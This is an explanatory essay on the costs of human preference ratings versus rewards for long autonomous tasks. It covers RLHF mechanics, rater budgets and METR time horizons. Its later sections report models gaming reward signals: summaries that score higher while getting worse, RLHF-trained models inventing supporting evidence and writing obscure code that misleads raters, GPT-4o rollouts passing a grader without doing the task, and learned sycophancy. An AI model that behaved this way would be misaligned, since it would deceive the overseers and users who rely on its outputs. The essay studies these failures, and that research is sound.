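# The cost of training signals: human ratings of short answers and rewards for long autonomous tasks

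## How scores train a language model, and the claim about their cost

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and when given control of a computer, it produces commands in the same way. Developers train the model in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of existing material. In post-training, it attempts tasks people want done, people or programs score the attempts, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

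Some of those scores take far more time and resources to produce than others. A paid worker can compare two short answers in minutes. To score a job that would keep an engineer busy for a day, a developer needs a software environment where the model can do the job, hours of running time, and a reliable way to check whether the result works. Language models became fluent and persuasive in conversation well before they could carry out long jobs on their own. One explanation is that they improved first at tasks where feedback was easier to get.

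### How a score changes a model

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which together determine the probability of each possible next token. In pre-training, a program takes a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody has to judge the model's predictions, because the passage already contains the right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's published account of testing GPT-4o, lists the model's pre-training data as public web pages, code and mathematics, images, audio and video, plus paywalled content and archives that OpenAI obtained through partnerships.

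A model fresh from pre-training is a mimic. A question may draw an answer from it, or five more questions, since both occur on web pages. Post-training gives it a direction, in a cycle of three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt and makes one complete attempt, a *rollout*. A rollout may be three sentences of advice or several hundred commands typed into a computer.
2. A judge turns the rollout into a number, the *reward signal*. A person who judges is a *rater*. A program that judges, or a second model following a written rubric, is a *grader*.
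3. The training program shifts the weights, so that rollouts like the high-scoring ones become more probable and rollouts like the low-scoring ones less so.

In its simplest textbook form the shift is

change in weights = η × (r − b) × ∇ log p(rollout)

where r is the reward, b is the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt, and p(rollout) is the probability the model gave to producing exactly that rollout. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to make the rollout more probable, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only one succeeds, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25. The successful attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each failure a push of −0.25.

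If all four attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero, and the developer has paid for four attempts that leave the weights unchanged. The formula also pushes every token in a rollout the same way, good decisions along with bad, because the log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens and a single number multiplies that sum. This is tolerable in a fifty-word answer, but crude when the rollout is several hundred commands long and one mistake in the middle ruined it.

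### What "long" means

A task's length is usually measured by how long a human expert needs to do it. The model's own running time is typically several times shorter on the tasks it completes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks while being timed, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

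For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its chance of success still differed widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

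The tasks also don't resemble most paid work. They are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with data on research work inside two companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A time horizon is a poor guide to how much of a person's job a model can do, though it is a fair way to compare models.

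### GPT-4o in August 2024

The difference in skill was plain in the system card for GPT-4o. Before releasing a model, OpenAI rated it for four kinds of dangerous capability: cybersecurity, biological and similar threats, persuasion, and autonomy. It rated GPT-4o low on everything except persuasion, where it wrote that the model's abilities "marginally cross into our medium risk threshold from low risk".

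GPT-4o's text narrowly reached "medium" for persuasion. OpenAI had people read articles by GPT-4o or talk to a chatbot running on it about selected political topics, then compared the shift in their opinions with the shift produced by professionally written articles. Overall, the model was no more persuasive than the human articles, but it did better in three of twelve cases. The voice version stayed at "low". In a study of more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, the model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, there was almost no measured effect, with 0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips.

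To test autonomy, OpenAI gave the model tools and tasks such as setting up an openly available language model on a rented cloud account. The model failed all 100 trials of tasks in self-replication and adaptation. In most rollouts it completed individual steps, like logging into a machine, but then often got stuck trying to fix simple mistakes by trial and error. A few rollouts satisfied the automated grader, but staff who read them found that the model had not done the task. In one case it had started a web server with the right interface but ignored the requirement that a language model produce the output. The model also scored 0 out of 10 on a selection of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR.

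"Medium" and "low" are positions against two separate risk thresholds, so the ratings don't show that GPT-4o was better at persuading than at acting on any common scale. The underlying test results are more informative. GPT-4o's writing was about as persuasive as that of professionals, but it usually failed at computer tasks that required many steps. It scored zero on self-replication and on METR's engineering tasks, and it solved 19% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, on the first try. With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. The model could produce the parts of a task but seldom combined them into a finished job, and a lack of coding knowledge doesn't fully explain this. It solved 95% of the coding questions OpenAI uses to interview researchers when allowed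 a hundred tries at each.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported from METR's latest update that by November 2026 leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents (models working through a job by themselves) succeeded without help 46% of the time on OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours.

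So the thing to explain is an order of arrival. Long tasks came later, and they did come.

### Barnes's argument

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) is an early statement of the cost explanation and draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. In the post, Barnes, who later founded METR, asked whether AI that is dangerously good at changing minds might appear before AI that can plan over long periods. Barnes gave several reasons to think it could, most of them about how easy persuasion is to train.

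Persuasion has a short horizon. A conversation lasts minutes or perhaps hours, so the model makes few decisions before the outcome is known. Feedback is plentiful. An advertiser can run two versions of an advertisement and count responses, or a developer can pay people to chat with the model and then report their opinions. By Barnes's estimate for the second method, $100 million at $20 an hour buys five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats, which is about $3.33 for each scored example. Plenty of people are skilled persuaders, so the model has good examples to imitate. Developers can also use quick stand-ins for the real goal, above all the attitude that the listener expresses during the conversation.

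Barnes argued that learning from a reward based on what the listener believed several days later would still be much easier than learning to act in the world "over days to years". A model acting over those longer periods takes far more actions before anyone knows the outcome, and each outcome takes far longer to collect.

Barnes drew a similar contrast between persuading and explaining. To train a model to persuade, the developer can "just ask labellers [raters] if they were persuaded". To train a model to explain things correctly, the developer needs experts in the subject to check the explanation. Both signals come from a short piece of text, but the expert check costs much more, so length is not the only thing that makes feedback expensive.

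Barnes had doubts, some of them about the quality of the easily collected signal. What people say they believe straight after a conversation may not be what they believe, and it may not last. Data on lasting changes that affect how people act is harder to get, though follow-up surveys can supply some of it. There was also reason to suspect that people are hard to persuade. Evolution should have favoured those who resist manipulation, political canvassing seemed to have little or no effect, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But Barnes also suggested that personal attention had always been scarce, and that an AI companion might sway someone about as much as an opinionated spouse.

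The odds in the post are correspondingly modest. Barnes considered three kinds of system and asked whether each would become possible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning, given something like $100 million of dedicated effort:

| System | What it would achieve, with a chance of about one half | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | A person warned that it may lie still trusts it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
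| Companion | After some months, a person is attached to it and takes on opinions from it as from a charismatic partner | 30% |
| Assistant | A person relies on it for advice and lets it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", but all of them are below one half, so the post is not a confident forecast that persuasion would come first.

Barnes's argument also involves factors other than cost. Human examples have most of their effect in pre-training, before anyone pays for a score. The web has many finished speeches, advertisements and opinion columns, but far fewer complete records of an engineer's week, including the mistakes and fixes. If imitation accounts for most of GPT-4o's skill with words, cheap ratings deserve less of the credit. A short horizon also makes a task easier to perform, as well as cheaper to score. Persuasion has all of these advantages,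 so the GPT-4o results fit Barnes's argument but don't show which advantage explains them.

The argument also differs from the history in what raters were asked. Barnes imagined raters reporting whether a model had changed their minds, but developers mostly asked raters which of two answers was better. The GPT-4o card describes aligning the model to "human preferences", which is different from deliberately training it to change opinions. Barnes also warned that feedback from satisfied customers will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody sets out to build a persuader. Persuasiveness would then be a by-product of ordinary ratings, but whether raters' preferences push models that way is an empirical question.

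### What one unit of signal costs

Comparing the price of a rating with the price of a test run leaves out too much. A fuller account has four parts: making the task, running the attempt, judging it, and how much the judgement teaches. As a rough formula,

cost per unit of learning = (M/n + R + J) / L

where M is the cost of making a task, n the number of attempts that share it, R the cost of running one attempt, J the cost of judging it, and L the amount the model learns from the result.

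For a short answer, M is close to nothing because somebody only has to type a question, and R is a few seconds of computing. Nearly all the money goes on J, the rater's time. Barnes's ten-minute chats differ slightly because the person has to take part in the conversation, so the $3.33 pays for both R and J.

Long tasks change where the money is spent. M is large because someone has to build the setting and make sure the task can be done in it, so reusing the task many times becomes important. R grows with every command the model issues. J can fall almost to zero if a program can check the result, as software tests do for code, but writing that program adds to M. If no program can check the result, J stays high. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, the general name for training on rewards,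 has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. It gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where the verdict may take months and experts may still disagree about it.

METR's testing gives some idea of the labour that goes into R and J, although its purpose is measurement, not training. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. This could in theory be done in a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people must review the runs that look like cheating.

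L is the easiest part to overlook because it doesn't appear on any invoice. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took ten seconds or ten hours, and it carries none if the result was certain beforehand. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials in a test. If it had received the same scores in training, its weights would not have changed. Even with a free environment and a perfect grader, the cost per unit of learning would have been infinite. By contrast, a rater can nearly always see some difference between two mediocre answers to an ordinary question.

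## Collecting human comparisons of short answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns raters' choices between answers into a reward signal. The developer collects comparisons, trains a second model to predict them, and uses this *reward model* to score the language model's attempts during training. Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their versions in enough detail to estimate what they cost.

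### Robots and video games

The modern version of the method began with comparisons of actions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used them to train programs to control simulated robots or play Atari video games, while hiding the score that such programs normally learn from. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips of one to two seconds each, and picked the better one. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. With 700 judgements per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots that learned from the true reward. On Atari games, even 5,500 judgements per game gave mixed results, and the program never beat the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

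The researchers estimated that 5,000 judgements took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. Computing for one Atari run cost about $25, so human feedback was no longer by far the largest expense. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, they also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which are hard to specify in a hand-written reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues later added recordings of expert play in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and their method beat pure imitation of the experts on seven of nine games.

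Human feedback on actions was quick to collect before anyone used it on chatbots, so the speed didn't depend on comparing language. The simulators ran fast, and a rater could judge a clip at a glance. Longer clips taught the program more per clip, but beyond a certain length the rating time grew in proportion to the clip's length.

### Prompts, answers and raters

The procedure for a language model has five steps: choosing prompts, sampling answers, having raters compare them, fitting the reward model to those comparisons, and training the language model against the reward model.

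Prompts cost very little. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts, which OpenAI's models summarised in under 48 tokens. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), learned mostly from requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test page. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters made up requests while chatting with an Anthropic model. A language model wrote another 369,000 prompts for the last step, working from about ten human examples at a time.

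A model has to give tolerable answers before comparisons are worth paying for. In the first phase of InstructGPT, OpenAI therefore trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 training prompts. Meta did the same for its chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company stopped at 27,540 written examples and shifted its effort to comparisons because the model's own answers were often as good as the raters'. A language model can produce two different answers to the same prompt because it picks its tokens partly at random. Meta also took the two answers from different versions of the model to make the pairs more varied.

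The rater then picks the better answer. Christiano and colleagues had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and the language teams continued to use comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. This saves reading time, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed the problem, though 36 pairs from one ranking still provide less information than 36 pairs from different prompts.

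Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, and paid them by the hour. They trained the raters on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. On one subset of the data, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Bai and colleagues relied mainly on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Early on, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The team checked how well these workers wrote, assuming that good writers would be good judges, but didn't filter them by the quality of their choices. The workers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

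Noisy labels were still usable. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding the raters with the poorest agreement did not improve the reward model, and that excluding low-confidence labels made it worse. Taking a majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the cost, so the team usually bought one label per comparison, as did Ouyang and colleagues. More labels don't cancel out faults that raters share, and identifying those faults is a separate problem.

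### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is typically a copy of a language model with a new final layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise contests into scores, gives that number its meaning:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any gap in scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 0 or nearly 100%. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss and adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce it:

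loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater picks B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. The update to the scores is proportional to the prediction error, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the less expected choice changes the scores more than twice as much. After a small update in the first case, the scores might be 1.3 and 0.3. The predicted chance then rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

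Only the gap matters. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so OpenAI shifted the scores until human-written answers averaged zero.

Meta's raters also marked how much better the preferred answer was on a four-point scale, and Meta changed the loss to push the two answers' scores further apart when the preference was strong. On test data, Meta's helpfulness reward model correctly predicted 81% of the "significantly better" choices, but only 55% of those where the rater was unsure or saw a negligible difference.

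Reward models become more accurate with more comparisons, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues tried between 8,000 and 64,000, and each doubling added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. Meta collected more than a million and still saw no plateau. Some of the data is free. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, Bai and colleagues first trained their reward models on votes from sites such as StackExchange and Reddit. People will also compare answers directly out of interest. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a public site that ranks models by visitors' votes, had gathered about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024.

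### Training against it

The last step needs no raters. It is the usual training cycle, in which the reward model scores each attempt, and each attempt ends after one answer.

The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, though, so the language model can learn to write poor answers that score well. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models, optimizing each more strongly for the reward than the last. Raters liked the summaries better at first. Then quality fell while the predicted scores kept rising, until a higher score went with a lower chance that people would like the summary.

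The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total reward = r(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take an answer with a reward of 2.0 that the current model is about 22,000 times as likely to produce as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 10. The summarising project set β at 0.05, which makes the penalty 0.5 and the total 1.5. InstructGPT used 0.02, for a total of 1.8. Anthropic used 0.001, for a total of 1.99, and Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have left the penalty out. InstructGPT's RLHF training also included predicting pre-training text, because without this the model had become worse at some standard language tests.

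The other safeguard is to keep collecting comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. A language model also changes as it trains, and it starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For this reason, Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly for about five weeks, and Meta collected new comparisons in weekly batches as it trained five successive versions.

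### A budget for 50,000 comparisons

The published projects differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand:

| Project | What the rater compared | Comparisons | Time and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | 3–5 seconds each; about $36 for 5,000 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries of a Reddit post | 64,832 | Hourly pay; thousands of hours |
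| Ouyang and colleagues | Four to nine answers, ranked | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts, each worth 6 to 36 pairs | About 40 contractors; 17 of 19 surveyed called the pay fair |
| Bai and colleagues | Two replies at each turn of a chat | About 162,000 | A mix of pay per task and pay per hour |
| *Llama 2* | Two replies in a chat | 1,418,091 | Weekly batches from outside firms |

A medium-sized project might collect 50,000 comparisons at two minutes each and pay raters $20 an hour. Barnes, who had helped hire raters for the summarising project, used the same wage in the 2021 estimate.

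50,000 × 2 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours

1,667 hours × $20 = about $33,300, or 67 cents a comparison

Two minutes per comparison is plausible for short texts. At that speed, Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons would have taken about 2,160 hours, which fits their report of "thousands of labeler hours".

The larger saving comes afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser on a million attempts. Having a rater spend two minutes on each would have taken 33,000 hours and cost $667,000, and the training program would have had to wait for each rating. With a reward model, the $33,300 covers all million attempts, at 3.3 cents each, and a second million would add nothing to the raters' bill. In the earlier cost formula, most of J, the cost of judging, becomes a fixed cost, so the amount per attempt falls as the number of attempts grows.

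Computing was cheap too. Training the larger summariser took the equivalent of one graphics processor (GPU) running for about 320 days. That comes to 28 seconds of GPU time per attempt, including writing the summary, scoring it and updating the weights. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $15,000, or 1.5 cents per attempt.

Refreshing the comparisons raises the total to about $167,000 in wages for five rounds of 50,000. That is still small beside the cost of making the model. InstructGPT's fine-tuning, including the imitation phase, used under 2% of the computing that had gone into pre-training GPT-3. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of 40 contractors.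 This is good evidence that a small amount of feedback can greatly change how a model answers, but much weaker evidence that it can add new abilities, since pre-training had already supplied the knowledge and the grammar.

### When comparisons are expensive

Human comparisons can be expensive to buy. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Buyers should expect to discard much of the early batches. Larger efforts cost millions of dollars, and some of the data they buy is never used in a finished model. Older data is a poor substitute because the comparisons should involve answers from the model being trained or a closely related one.

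At the wage and speed assumed above, $500,000 would pay for 750,000 comparisons. But a contract also has to cover the vendor's work recruiting, training and managing the raters, and some subjects need people who earn far more than $20 an hour. According to Lambert, buyers of mathematics and coding data have to book weeks ahead. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check two technical answers, each comparison costs $25, and 50,000 of them cost $1.25 million. This supports Barnes's point about training a model to explain things correctly, because the cost of judging equally short answers can differ almost fortyfold.

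A reward model reduces this cost too. Spread over a million attempts, paying the specialists costs $1.25 per attempt. But the reward model has to learn what the specialists know, not just what a correct answer tends to look like.

Comparisons also become less informative as the model improves. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing an early model's summary with a human one, but only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained model. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar pattern with simulated walking figures. They had 50 people judge each pair of clips and compared the results with labels computed from the true reward. The crowd's labels worked better at the start, when the figures mostly flailed. After the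 last round of feedback, a figure learning to stand earned 61% of the benchmark reward with the crowd's labels and 96% with the computed ones. People could no longer tell which of two nearly correct attempts was better. In the cost formula, L falls while J stays the same or rises.

### AI judges

A language model can also compare the answers. The developer gives it the prompt and both answers, asks which is better, and uses its choice in the same procedure. Meta tried this with GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 matched the raters' choice on 58.6% of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, against 63.2% for Meta's reward model, which had trained on more than a million human judgements. GPT-4 had no special training for this task and still beat the two publicly available reward models in the test, which scored 52.8% and 53.8%.

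Using a model to compare answers costs much less than paying raters. One of Meta's comparisons, including the earlier conversation, is about a thousand tokens long. If a model costs $3 per million input tokens, reading 50,000 comparisons costs about $150, less than a hundredth of the raters' wages in the budget above.

Lambert reports that by 2026 many teams new to RLHF had stopped buying human comparisons and instead used AI feedback or reward models that others had already trained. Some requests don't need a judge at all. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the example of an instruction to answer in lowercase, where a few lines of code can label the pair for free. The leading companies don't publish the balance of human and AI feedback behind their latest models, so it is unknown how far they have moved away from human comparisons. Much of the paid human work has shifted to writing prompts and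 to tasks at the limit of what models can do. Companies still pay for human comparisons to test finished products. Arena, the business that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests.

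## What raters reward when they have only the text and a few minutes

Short time limits encourage mistakes that raters share, and buying more ratings doesn't remove them. A rater who has two minutes and no way to check the answers still has to choose one, and can judge only by how confident each answer sounds, how long and orderly it is, and whether it agrees with what the rater or the user already thinks.

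The reward model's training data includes those choices but not the reasons for them. If the chosen answers tend to sound confident, the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, and training makes them more common whether or not they are right.

A developer wants correct answers, but pays people to rate answers and then trains on a reward model's prediction of their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how training can raise both the predicted and the actual approval without making the answers more correct.

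### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or technical language. Online workers then marked the errors they found in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

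| Style of answer | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found fewer errors in the styles where the researchers found more. The researchers' figures are rough because they cover only about 60 answers per style, and the researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

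Workers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. But the job paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

Separate groups of workers rated the answers for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the quality ratings, or good answers may sound more assertive. In an earlier round, refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Longer answers scored better until they became repetitive. Workers also reported more factual errors when the same answer appeared under the wrong question, apparently because a bad overall impression affected how they judged the details.

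### Agreement

*Sycophancy* is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early assistant. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used the labels to predict the rater's choice. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of the rater's choice, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

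The same team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 popular misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no reasons. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They often couldn't tell which answer was true, and since none of them had written the prompts, flattery doesn't explain their choice of wrong answers.

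Newer work finds a weaker pull towards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. The grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 test cases.

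In Anthropic's comparisons, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of this preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had the facts right.

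The exceptions depended on who was rating. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's voters, 3.4 among Anthropic's raters and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment's raters worked on a project about differing values. The three datasets also contain different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

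### How a slight preference grows

A weak preference in the ratings can still produce a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal end point of training is

p_new(answer) ∝ p_start(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β)

where r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means "in proportion to".

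Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers before training, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference is a reward gap of 0.1. With β at 0.05, the value OpenAI used for its summariser, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the trained model agrees with the mistake in 65% of its answers.

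Real training stops short of this ideal, and rewards vary among agreeing answers, so 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast. The result also depends on the starting rate. If the model had agreed with the mistake in only 0.1% of its answers before training, the same training would raise that to 0.7%.

Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models. They took factual questions that came with a false hint or a challenge from the user, and for each one generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement with the error more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

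Optimising for approval can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, which fits the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got with Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the model's reinforcement learning, while others fell when the researchers used its reward model to pick the best of several answers from an earlier model. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training and imitation of written examples probably contributed to it.

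### A long story and three minutes

Wen and colleagues compared raters' approval directly with correctness, using 150 hours of human rating. They trained two models with about seven billion weights each. One answered two-option questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for competition-style problems. Correctness could be checked reliably on both tasks, because panels of three to five people had settled the answers to the reading questions with no time limit, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

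For the reading task, the team hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests, earning up to $9 per judgement. For each task, the raters saw outputs on 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

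The team trained the reading model against one of two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of the reading task and the other to comparisons from Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so the team instead rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

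| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column shows the false-positive rate, which the team calculated only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Guessing at random would give a 50% error rate on the reading task, so those raters began only a little better than chance and, with the task-specific reward, ended up doing worse than chance.

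The raters tried as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence, whereas afterwards it invented evidence that supported its answer. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied on tests instead of reading it. One faulty program passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

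In an appendix, the team repeated the training with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than before. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so the explanations remained unconvincing and raters often marked themselves unsure. Someone comparing models by approval alone could easily have preferred the less accurate one.

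A later check casts doubt on how typical these results are. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the training code and found that it cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. This left about 86–88% of the examples without the information needed to answer the question, so the reading model mostly couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward models were never given the stories, so they couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

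Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

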